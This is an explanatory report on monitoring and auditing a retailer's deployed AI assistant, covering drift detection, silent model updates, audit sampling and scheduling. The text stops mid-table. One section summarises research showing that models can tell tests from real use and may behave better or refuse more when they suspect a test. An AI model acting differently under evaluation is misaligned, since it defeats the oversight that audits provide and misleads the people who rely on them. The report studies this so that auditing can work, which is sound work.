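The returns test works because a reviewer can label an answer the same day. Other answers take longer to label. If the assistant tells a customer that a noisy fridge is fine, the retailer may not find out the answer was wrong until the fridge fails.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift that made a mental-health classifier less accurate. Tests on the three most important inputs found no change, and another check on the inputs never raised an alarm. A third check raised occasional alarms, but they were unrelated to the size of the drift. A detector that measured the classifier's precision against true outcomes detected the decline soon after it began if the outcomes arrived immediately. With realistic delays of months to years, it never raised an alarm during the simulation.

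Researchers have extended sequential tests to such conditions. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a 2022 method that tracks a deployed model's errors even when labels arrive late. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to detect when a model's risk exceeds a set limit, without assuming how the data will change. These methods control false alarms, but they can't react to outcomes nobody has observed yet.

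*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes another approach, combining a few true labels with many automated ones. Suppose an AI judge reads 100,000 of the assistant's answers and marks 2% as wrong. People then check a random 500 of them and find 15 errors, where the judge had marked 10. The judge's rate in that sample was one percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 3%. This works even if the judge is biased, but the human labels have to be recent, because labels from six months ago correct for the errors the judge was making then.

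Li tested a monitor of this kind that used a cheap AI judge on every item and an expensive one on a sample. It detected a simulated decline at 21–43% of the cost of running the expensive judge on everything. The decline affected only one topic, and when it was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that scored each topic separately did.

### An experiment on chest X-rays

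Without labels, an operator can only compare new data with old, and an alarm may not mean that performance has fallen. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chest X-rays in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They used two public models to check for five conditions, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

The researchers set aside 2,000 X-rays as a reference and another 2,000 for monitoring. They altered the second set in 30 ways, applying ten kinds of change, such as blur, rotation, noise and brightness, at three strengths each. Two monitors then checked for drift using a version of MMD. One used a summary of the model's internal activations, and the other used the model's scores for the five conditions.

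Each monitor compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the researchers shuffled the 400 images into two random groups 999 times. The monitor raised an alarm if a difference at least as large as the original one appeared in at most about 5% of the shuffles.

They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1). A higher score means worse predictions. Because they had the same images before and after each alteration, they could measure how much it worsened the predictions.

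They also made a change that could do no harm. They shifted the internal activations in a direction that the model's final layer ignores, so that all its outputs stayed the same. The results were:

| Condition | Internal monitor raised an alarm | Output monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images, both models | 97% | 52% |
| Internal shift with no effect on outputs | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
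| Unaltered reference images, first model | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Unaltered reference images, second model | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The internal monitor correctly detected a change in all six cases in the second row, but none of those changes was harmful.

The researchers then checked whether the size of a signal could predict the rise in the Brier score for kinds of alteration they had left out of the fitting. The shift in the average predicted probability worked best, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm. Neither internal signal clearly beat that guess. But when they measured harm as a loss of AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, an internal signal had the lowest error. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a monitor.

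Both models scored below the quality threshold that the researchers had set in advance, but the researchers disclosed this and used them anyway. When they repeated the experiment with two other models that passed a separate quality check, the internal monitor again raised an alarm for all six harmless shifts and the output monitor for none. When the researchers shifted the outputs directly, the output monitor caught all four of the larger shifts, which made predictions worse, and the internal monitor caught none. Neither monitor can therefore replace the other. Because the shifts were artificial, the alarm rates don't show how often real hospital changes would trigger an alarm.

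*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined a natural change, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it at a Canadian hospital group. A detector that combined images and model outputs flagged the first wave after a delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed stable.

A stable average can hide a problem. When the researchers varied the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual diseases were more sensitive. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images, the detector picked up a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it found no significant change at any level they tried. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

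*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) found natural changes that reduced the performance of a model predicting death within two weeks. The study used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its detector, which needed no labels, flagged a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. A switch to a more sensitive heart test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

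They also report that retraining the model after alarms raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure seems inconsistent with the paper's other results. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet the paper gives it scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for several groups of patients.

### Detecting silent model updates

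The retailer can check whether its supplier has changed the model by sending the same prompts every day, so that customers' behaviour can't affect the result. But replies vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the retailer needs to compare many of them or use a more sensitive signal.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses log probabilities, which express how likely the model was to produce each possible next token, to detect changes in a model. Log probabilities vary slightly between runs, so the method uses a statistical test rather than checking for an exact match. It works only if the supplier provides log probabilities, and 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, provided them.

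*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects model changes from output text alone. It searches for prompts for which the two or more most likely next tokens are almost equally likely. At a low temperature setting, the model nearly always chooses the most likely token, so even a slight change to the model can alter its reply to these prompts. The method sends them repeatedly and compares the distribution of replies over time. In tests on small model changes, it performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities and cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

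A customer may also want to know whether a supplier is providing the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares an API's replies with those of an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own computer. It is designed to detect cheaper compressed versions, harmful retraining and complete substitutes. The test avoids unusual query patterns, because a dishonest supplier could recognise them and send those queries to the real model. It requires a copy of the model, so it can't be used to check a model that the developer keeps private.

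None of these tests shows whether the assistant has become better or worse. An alarm is a reason to start a triggered audit, or at least to repeat the retailer's own quality tests.

Silent updates can also affect the monitor. If the retailer uses an AI judge to score the assistant and the scores fall, either the assistant or the judge may have changed. To tell which, Li proposes having people label a fixed set of examples, called anchors, before monitoring begins. The current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and a betting test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. The assistant can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the method attributes the drop to the judge.

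Li tested this on two real changes to the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. A stricter prompt for the judge also triggered false alarms in the main monitor, and the method correctly attributed them to the judge in 110 of 120 such runs. In the other ten, an operator who trusted the result might have rolled back an assistant that was working properly. The method could also miss a real decline in the assistant if the judge changed at about the same time, because the rule would attribute the change only to the judge.

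## What does a periodic audit examine?

A drift alarm can show that the retailer's assistant has changed, but not whether the retailer's safeguards still work or who should have prevented the problem. An auditor has to answer those questions from evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from testing. A test produces a result, such as 12 wrong answers out of 200, while an auditor judges whether the test results, logs and documents together support a claim, and states the limits of that judgement.

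### Scope

The auditor starts by deciding which parts of the system to examine. The retailer's assistant consists of a rented language model, the retailer's instructions, an order database, a list of withdrawn products, a monitor, and the staff who respond to alerts. An audit can easily leave out the parts that outside suppliers control. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 audit requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th, which covers outside components and suppliers. The researchers haven't yet tested the list in real audits.

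Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the possible scope into three levels: the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. They wrote for developers of the most advanced models, but the levels also suit a retailer that rents one:

| Level | Question about the customer assistant | How fast findings go out of date | What an audit at this level can't show |
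|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How often does it call a withdrawn product safe? | Fast | Whether anyone would notice and correct the answer |
| System | Does the monitor raise an alert, and does a reviewer respond in time? | At a medium pace | How often the model gives dangerous answers in the first place |
| Governance | Who approves a new model, and who can switch the assistant off? | Slowly | Whether the technical safeguards work |

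Findings about the model itself go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards and developers keep changing it. Logging and access controls change less often, and rules about who makes which decisions change least. If the retailer's supplier updates the model, earlier test results may no longer apply. But a finding that nobody is responsible for the withdrawn-products list remains true until someone takes on the job. Gomez and colleagues judged the speeds in the table themselves and did not measure them.

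The 2017 data breach at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, illustrates the limits of a governance audit. Equifax had written risk registers and incident policies, but it left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Auditing all three levels costs the most, but auditors may find a fault at one level that they missed at another.

The auditor also has to decide which uses of the assistant count. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an audit may cover only reasonable use, which requires deciding what is reasonable. For example, a customer might pretend to be a repair engineer and persuade the assistant to approve a dangerous kettle. The auditor should decide whether such a case counts before reading any conversations, so that the results can't influence the decision.

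### Criteria

A claim such as "the assistant is safe" is too vague to audit. Owotogbe and colleagues say that a claim should specify the system or component, the acceptable behaviour, the pass mark and the conditions. The retailer could claim that the assistant and its monitor together let through advice to keep using a withdrawn product in fewer than 1 in 10,000 text conversations in English and Spanish. A pass would not cover conversations with photos or in French, because evidence from one condition doesn't automatically apply to another.

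Who sets the pass mark also matters. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* distinguishes an audit against outside standards from an assessment, which compares a company with its own goals. If the retailer set its own pass mark at 1 violation in 500 conversations, its current rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass.

### Access

What an auditor can establish depends on what the company provides. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), white-box access (examining the model's internals) and outside-the-box access (examining code, data and documents). Logs and staff interviews add further evidence:

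| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the assistant answers a particular question dangerously today | How often customers ask that question, and why the answer is wrong |
| Logs | What the assistant told customers, and how often | What the retailer failed to record, and often the cause |
| Model internals | How the model processes the questions it gets wrong | Whether staff follow their procedures |
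| Code, documents and staff | How the retailer designed its safeguards, and how people use them in practice | How the assistant behaves in cases that nobody has tested or logged |

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurer whose customers complain about high prices. Just by submitting test applications, an auditor can find that people in some parts of town get higher quotes. With access to the insurer's systems, the auditor can also find the cause: the model relies on old data from a time when those areas had more young drivers and more reported accidents.

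Different auditors usually get different levels of access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers can normally only query the system, while a company's own teams can examine everything. Independent auditors working with the company have a level of access between these two, and regulators may have partial to full access.

Documents can mislead an auditor who has no evidence of what people do. Suppose the retailer's policy requires staff to update the withdrawn-products list every week, but the file's history shows that the last update was on 12 April, and an interview reveals that the employee responsible left that month. An auditor who had only the policy would have concluded that the retailer had a sound procedure. Gomez and colleagues say that without interviews, incident records and similar evidence, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether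 it works. If a company withholds necessary evidence, they say, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the conclusions.

Companies can have good reasons to restrict access. For a developer of advanced models, the concern is that a leaked model could cause catastrophic harm. For the retailer, the main concern would be customers' personal data. Gomez and colleagues describe a compromise in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, access to the internal reasoning of two models but limited how long the access lasted and how fast Apollo could use it.

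### Sampling

Suppose the auditor reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations are all clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To get a 95% upper bound, the auditor finds the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

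*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean conversations, the upper bound is about 1%. For an assistant with a million conversations a month, that still allows 10,000 violations. The true rate in this example is 0.1%, so the auditor would have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong:

| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound | Violations a month at that bound | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
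| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Almost zero |

The retailer claimed a rate below 1 in 10,000, so the auditor would need about 30,000 clean conversations to support that claim. At two minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours.

The rule holds only if the sample is random and the reader notices every violation. If the reader notices only 80% of them, the bound for 300 conversations rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the reader notices every violation and finds one in the 300, the bound is about 1.6%. The bound applies only to the period the sample came from.

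The auditor can read far fewer conversations by sampling where violations are likely. Suppose 5,000 of the month's conversations concern withdrawn products, and all 1,000 violations are among them. The violation rate in that group is 20%, so a random sample of 15 conversations from it would have a 96% chance of containing at least one violation. If the retailer later fixes the problem, the auditor could support the 1-in-10,000 claim with about 150 clean conversations from this group, because 100 violations among 5,000 conversations is a rate of 2%, or 3/150.

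This works only if the auditor can find those 5,000 conversations. The retailer's outdated list would miss some of them, so the auditor also needs the makers' safety notices, and order records for customers who write only "my white kettle". A random sample of all conversations is still useful for finding violations where nobody expected them.

### Tests and interviews

The log contains only questions that customers asked, so the auditor can also write test questions about withdrawn products in various wordings and languages, and ask each one several times because the replies can vary. One question should be about a product withdrawn the day before, to check how quickly the retailer updates its list.

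The auditor can also test the response to a violation by posing as a customer and sending a question likely to produce a dangerous reply. If the assistant gives one, the auditor times how long someone takes to phone with a warning. Gomez and colleagues consider this realism the main advantage of a system-level audit, which can show whether logs, alerts and response teams work under real conditions.

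Auditors can use interviews to understand what the tests reveal. They learn more by asking a reviewer to go through the last real alert step by step than by asking what the procedure is. If the reviewer admits to closing alerts unread on busy days, the auditor can check the log for alerts closed within a few seconds.

### Findings, repair and follow-up

Suppose the auditor finds three violations in 3,000 random conversations. The report could present the main finding like this:

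- **Result:** the estimated violation rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.3%, so the assistant fails the 0.01% pass mark.
- **Cause:** nobody has updated the withdrawn-products list since 12 April.
- **Limits:** the audit did not cover photos or languages other than English and Spanish.

The retailer then has to fix the problem while customers are still using the assistant. Vadlamani and colleagues note that such repairs are too urgent for full retraining, and this retailer couldn't retrain a rented model anyway. But it can update the list, have makers' notices added to it automatically, and make a named employee responsible for checking it. It should also search the log for customers who received dangerous advice and phone them.

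After a repair, the auditor should check that it worked. Farley and Lansang describe a hypothetical AI tool that adds polls to news articles. Its supplier discovers that some polls are inappropriate and bans certain words, but never checks whether the ban worked. The tool then adds a poll asking readers to guess how a woman died. In a similar real case in 2023, an automatically generated Microsoft poll about the cause of a woman's death appeared beside a *Guardian* article. Microsoft then switched off such polls for all news articles.

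A follow-up should use new questions as well as the original ones, because engineers may have fixed only the examples in the report.

### Models that recognise a test

One objection to audits is that an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured whether models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. The models' AUROC for ranking test transcripts above real ones was 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

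These results show what models can do when asked to look for a test, but not how often they think about being tested without a prompt, or whether such thoughts affect their behaviour.

Models often give no outward sign that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internals are public. A simple probe of each model's internal activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models took a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The probe's scores barely predicted which outputs did contain one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model failed to recognise a test just because it didn't mention it.

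The rate of such remarks varies widely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to make it less likely to mention being in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about testing to more refusals and inflated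 safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely even without mentioning a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which spontaneous remarks about testing had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour.

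Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

The retailer's auditor can partly avoid the problem by using the log, which contains conversations with real customers. If the assistant fails 1% of test questions about withdrawn products but 20% of similar questions in the log, the test results are misleading. The auditor can also replay real conversations and have the assistant answer the last message again. These should be the assistant's own conversations, because Li and colleagues found that conversations written by a different model keep traces of that model's style, which affect whether they look like tests.

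Logs are less useful for assessing rare and severe dangers. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a weapon can't wait for enough real cases, so it has to rely on tests, even though the model may recognise them as tests.

### Auditors paid by the company they audit

Another objection is that auditors may be lenient towards the company that pays them. A company's own auditors know its systems well and can keep sensitive data in-house, but they have less credibility with outsiders. Outside firms look more independent, but they may depend on the client's fees or sell the client other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company reports to the board and can bring in outside specialists.

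The best evidence on payment comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

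- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was typically less than the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

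The researchers later had engineers repeat some measurements at plants under the old system too. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the repeat measurements put the figure at 56%. The new system reduced this gap by about 80%:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reported and measured compliance | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
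| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit. Under the old system, a high share of auditors' readings fell in that range, which suggests that many auditors invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

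The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began. Some false reporting continued. A few very dirty plants under the old system made the estimated fall in pollution larger. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations, though they believed those readings were genuine.

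The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Engineers can measure particles in smoke with an instrument, but two reviewers may disagree about whether an AI's reply was dangerous. AI audits are easier to check in one respect, because a second auditor can read the same logged conversations as the first. Gujarat's engineers usually arrived days after the auditor, when a plant's pollution might have changed.

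Farley and Lansang call for mandatory AI audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. They draw on experience from financial auditing, not on an experiment with AI auditors.

### Audits as false reassurance

A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes people stop looking for problems. The German Marshall Fund calls this "audit-washing". One of its examples is an outside privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against Google during the same period, including in cases that suggested the company had broken federal wiretapping law.

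Even a critical audit may achieve little. In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) commissioned a civil rights audit, and the final report in 2020 described some of the company's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. But the company did not have to follow the recommendations, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

The retailer could mislead its customers in the same way by advertising a "successful safety audit" based on 300 clean conversations. It should publish the audit's scope and criteria, the auditors' access, the sample size and any problems it hasn't fixed, so that others can judge the result. A reader could then use the 3/*n* rule to work out that there might be up to 10,000 violations a month.

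## How often should a deployed system be audited?

The retailer's withdrawn-products list has not been updated since 12 April. If auditors come only on 12 January each year, they will find this fault after nine months. They would find a fault that began on 11 January after one day. If faults are equally likely to begin at any time and only audits can find them, they last half the audit interval on average, which is six months with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

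### A simple cost model

More frequent audits shorten the delay but cost more. To find the best balance, let *T* be the interval between audits in years, *c* the cost of one audit, *r* the number of new faults per year, and *h* the harm one fault would do if it lasted a year. A fault here means a lasting defect, such as an outdated list, not a single bad reply.

The retailer carries out 1/*T* audits a year, which cost *c*/*T*. Each fault lasts *T*/2 years on average and does *hT*/2 of harm. The total is

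yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

−*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2 = 0

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

If an audit costs $50,000, two faults begin each year, and each would do $400,000 of harm in a year, the best interval between audits is √(100,000/800,000) ≈ 0.35 years, or about 4.2 months.

If live monitoring promptly catches 80% of the faults, only 0.4 faults a year are left for audits to find, so the best interval between audits rises to √(100,000/160,000) ≈ 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months.

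| Audit interval | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost if monitoring catches 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $633,000 | $607,000 |
| 3 months | $300,000 | $220,000 |
| 4.2 months | $283,000 | $170,000 |
| 6 months | $300,000 | $140,000 |
| 9.5 months | $379,000 | $126,000 |
| 12 months | $450,000 | $130,000 |

The last column leaves out the cost of monitoring. In both columns, doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by only 25%, so the retailer can work with rough estimates, as long as they aren't wildly wrong.

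The model also depends on several assumptions:

- **Audits find every fault.** If each audit has only an 80% chance of finding a given fault, the average fault lasts 0.75*T* instead of 0.5*T*. Without monitoring, the best interval falls from 4.2 to 3.5 months.
- **Repairs are immediate.** If they take a month, the two yearly faults do an extra $67,000 of harm, however often the auditors come. Faster repairs may be a better use of money than more audits.
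- **Harm builds up steadily.** An outdated list does more damage the longer it lasts, but a single fire can kill someone on the first day. The retailer has to prevent that kind of harm by blocking dangerous replies, because even monthly audits would often come too late.
- **The retailer knows the monitor's recall.** This is the most important assumption. Recall here is the share of faults that the monitor catches, not the share of bad conversations.

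Suppose the retailer believes its monitor catches 80% of faults, so it audits every 9.5 months. If the monitor catches none, the yearly cost is $379,000, not the expected $126,000. The retailer might not notice, because a monitor that misses everything raises no alerts. The retailer should therefore keep to the shorter interval until an audit has estimated the monitor's recall from cases the monitor did not flag.

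### Fixed dates or surprise audits?

The cost model assumes that the schedule does not affect when faults occur. But employees who know the auditor comes every 12 January can update the list on 10 January and neglect it in February. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) call this "window dressing" and use an economic model to work out when inspections should be predictable.

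In the model, a firm sells a product whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, but quality can change by chance even when the firm does its best. Customers can't observe quality directly, so the firm's income depends on its reputation. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the true quality to everyone.

Effort costs the firm money now and pays off only if quality is still high at the next inspection. A distant inspection gives the firm little reason to make an effort, because it values later income less and quality may change again before then. The firm will keep making full effort only if, at every moment,

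E[e^(−*sτ*)] ≥ *q*

where *τ* is the time until the next inspection, E is the average over its possible dates, and *s* is the firm's discount rate plus the rate at which quality changes. The threshold *q* is higher when effort costs more.

With fixed dates, motivation is weakest just after an inspection, because the wait for the next one is longest then. The longest interval that keeps motivation strong enough is ln(1/*q*)/*s*. With random inspections at a constant average rate *m*, the expected wait is the same every day, and motivation is strong enough when *m*/(*m* + *s*) ≥ *q*.

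If *s* is 1 per year and *q* is 0.5 (invented values), fixed inspections are needed every 8.3 months, while random ones need to average only one every 12 months. Fixed dates are less efficient because they give the firm more motivation than it needs just before an inspection.

Random timing has a drawback if the regulator also wants information, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little new. Varas and colleagues prove that the best policy is either to inspect on a fixed date or to leave the firm alone for a set period and then inspect at random. Under the second policy, the regulator inspects some firms as soon as the period ends, and the rest face a constant chance of inspection from then on. The period can have zero length, which makes inspections random from the start.

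Varas and colleagues find that inspecting on fixed dates works best when inspections are cheap and effort costs the firm little, and that inspecting at random times works best when either is expensive.

In the retailer's cost model, if audits are completely random but just as frequent on average, the average fault lasts *T* instead of *T*/2, because more faults begin during the long gaps. Without monitoring, the lowest possible yearly cost rises from $283,000 to $400,000. The audits' unpredictability would have to halve the number of faults to make up the difference.

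A compromise is to hold one audit on a random day in each quarter. Faults then last about 0.58*T* on average, only 17% longer than with fixed dates. But after an audit on 2 January, the staff know that the next one won't come before April.

The best inspection schedule differs in other models because their assumptions differ. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models a worker whose project ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Inspections at fixed times are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and inspections at random times are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Keeping a safety list up to date is closer to delaying a breakdown. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm that can report its own violations, and finds that the best schedule is a fixed cycle of inspections that pauses while the firm is reporting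 a violation.

Varas and colleagues leave out fines, but expect that modest ones would favour fixed dates. They also assume that the regulator keeps to its policy. Outsiders can check this more easily with fixed dates, because they can see that a yearly audit didn't happen but may not know whether the retailer has skipped a surprise one.

Inspectors use random timing in practice. Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which injury rates fell by 9.4% at US workplaces that had random safety inspections, compared with uninspected ones. The comparison shows that the inspections reduced injuries, but not that random dates worked better than fixed ones.

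### What happens when people know the schedule

Air pollution monitoring provides field evidence on predictable checks. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied US sites that measured airborne particles on only one day in six. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates in advance, and counties that exceeded its limits faced costly restrictions. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

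Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been clean. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, and the gap disappeared when a site stopped monitoring. Both results suggest that people were responding to the schedule.

Local governments may have played a part. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings asking residents to pollute less. Industry mattered too. Counties with many makers of wood products, who can easily adjust their production, tended to have large gaps.

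The six-day schedule existed to save money. According to 1993 EPA figures that Zou cites, a site cost about $21,000 a year with measurements every six days and $41,000 with daily ones.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looked for the same pattern in data from 2016 to 2020. Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days at 35.7% of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, compared with 3.6% of 609 daily sites, which have unmonitored days when they go offline.

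This evidence is weaker than Zou's. The inspectors did not exclude unusual events such as wildfires, and their separate analysis of sites on the one-in-six schedule was inconclusive. They did not claim that anyone had cheated at any particular site. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors. Even so, it stopped publishing future schedules in December 2024 and agreed to build a tool that screens sites for suspicious gaps.

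Frequent measurement doesn't prevent gaming if the people being measured can see the results. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. According to a news report, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and lower the pollution the monitor recorded. A retailer that runs continuous audit tests should therefore be careful about showing staff the exact tests and live results.

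AI auditors have an advantage over the EPA because the system's log also covers the days between audits. Even when staff know the audit date, the auditor can check past days chosen at random. If reviewers handled alerts within ten minutes in the week before the audit but took three days in August, they clearly prepared for it. Staff must not be able to alter the log, and some checks, such as whether reviewers know how to switch the assistant off, still need an unannounced visit.

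### Annual, quarterly, triggered and continuous audits

Gomez and colleagues separate how often to update the audit plan from how often to examine each area in it. Professional standards for internal auditors require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. A company can therefore keep yearly audits but change what they cover.

Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years, and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues doubt that yearly audits are enough for the fastest-changing parts of an advanced AI developer. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between yearly audits.

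They compare four approaches, which the table applies to the retailer:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Staff can plan for it and sustain it | Findings may be out of date for months | Who may approve a new model or switch the assistant off |
| Quarterly or twice-yearly | Faults have less time to persist | It takes a lot of staff time | Repeated tests for dangerous answers after a serious incident |
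| Triggered | Auditors can examine a new problem quickly | It is narrower, and disrupts staff who may already be busy with the problem | The assistant's answers after a model update |
| Continuous | Automated tests find problems almost at once | It is expensive to set up, and someone has to check the tests | Whether the list matches makers' safety notices |

According to Gomez and colleagues, quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries because a formal audit often takes several weeks. They suggest keeping yearly audits as a baseline, examining the riskiest areas more often, and automating tests where possible. Their comparison draws on professional standards and reasoning, and they did not test whether companies that audit more often have fewer or shorter failures.

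Automation is appealing because cheaper checks can run more often. Under the cost model, if an automated check cost $5 and could find the same faults as a $50,000 audit, the best interval would be 1.3 days. But automated checks can find only faults that someone can express as a test. For example, software can compare the list with makers' notices every day, but it can't easily judge whether reviewers understand the alerts.

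A triggered audit also takes time. Gomez and colleagues put a rapid review at six to eight weeks. In the retailer's example, a fault left in place for seven weeks would do about $54,000 of harm, more than the cost of a full audit, so the retailer should restrict the affected feature before investigating.

### What should trigger an audit?

Scheduled audits suit faults that begin at random, but many faults begin with a change that the retailer knows about. If one of the two yearly faults arrives with a model update, and an audit triggered by that update finds it immediately, the scheduled audits have only one fault a year to find. The best interval between scheduled audits without monitoring then rises from 4.2 to 6 months.

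*Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* gives some theoretical support for timing audits in response to events. It models a worker whose effort makes harmful events less frequent, and finds that the best times to monitor depend on when past events occurred.

Workable triggers for the retailer include:

| Trigger | Why earlier findings may no longer apply | What to examine first |
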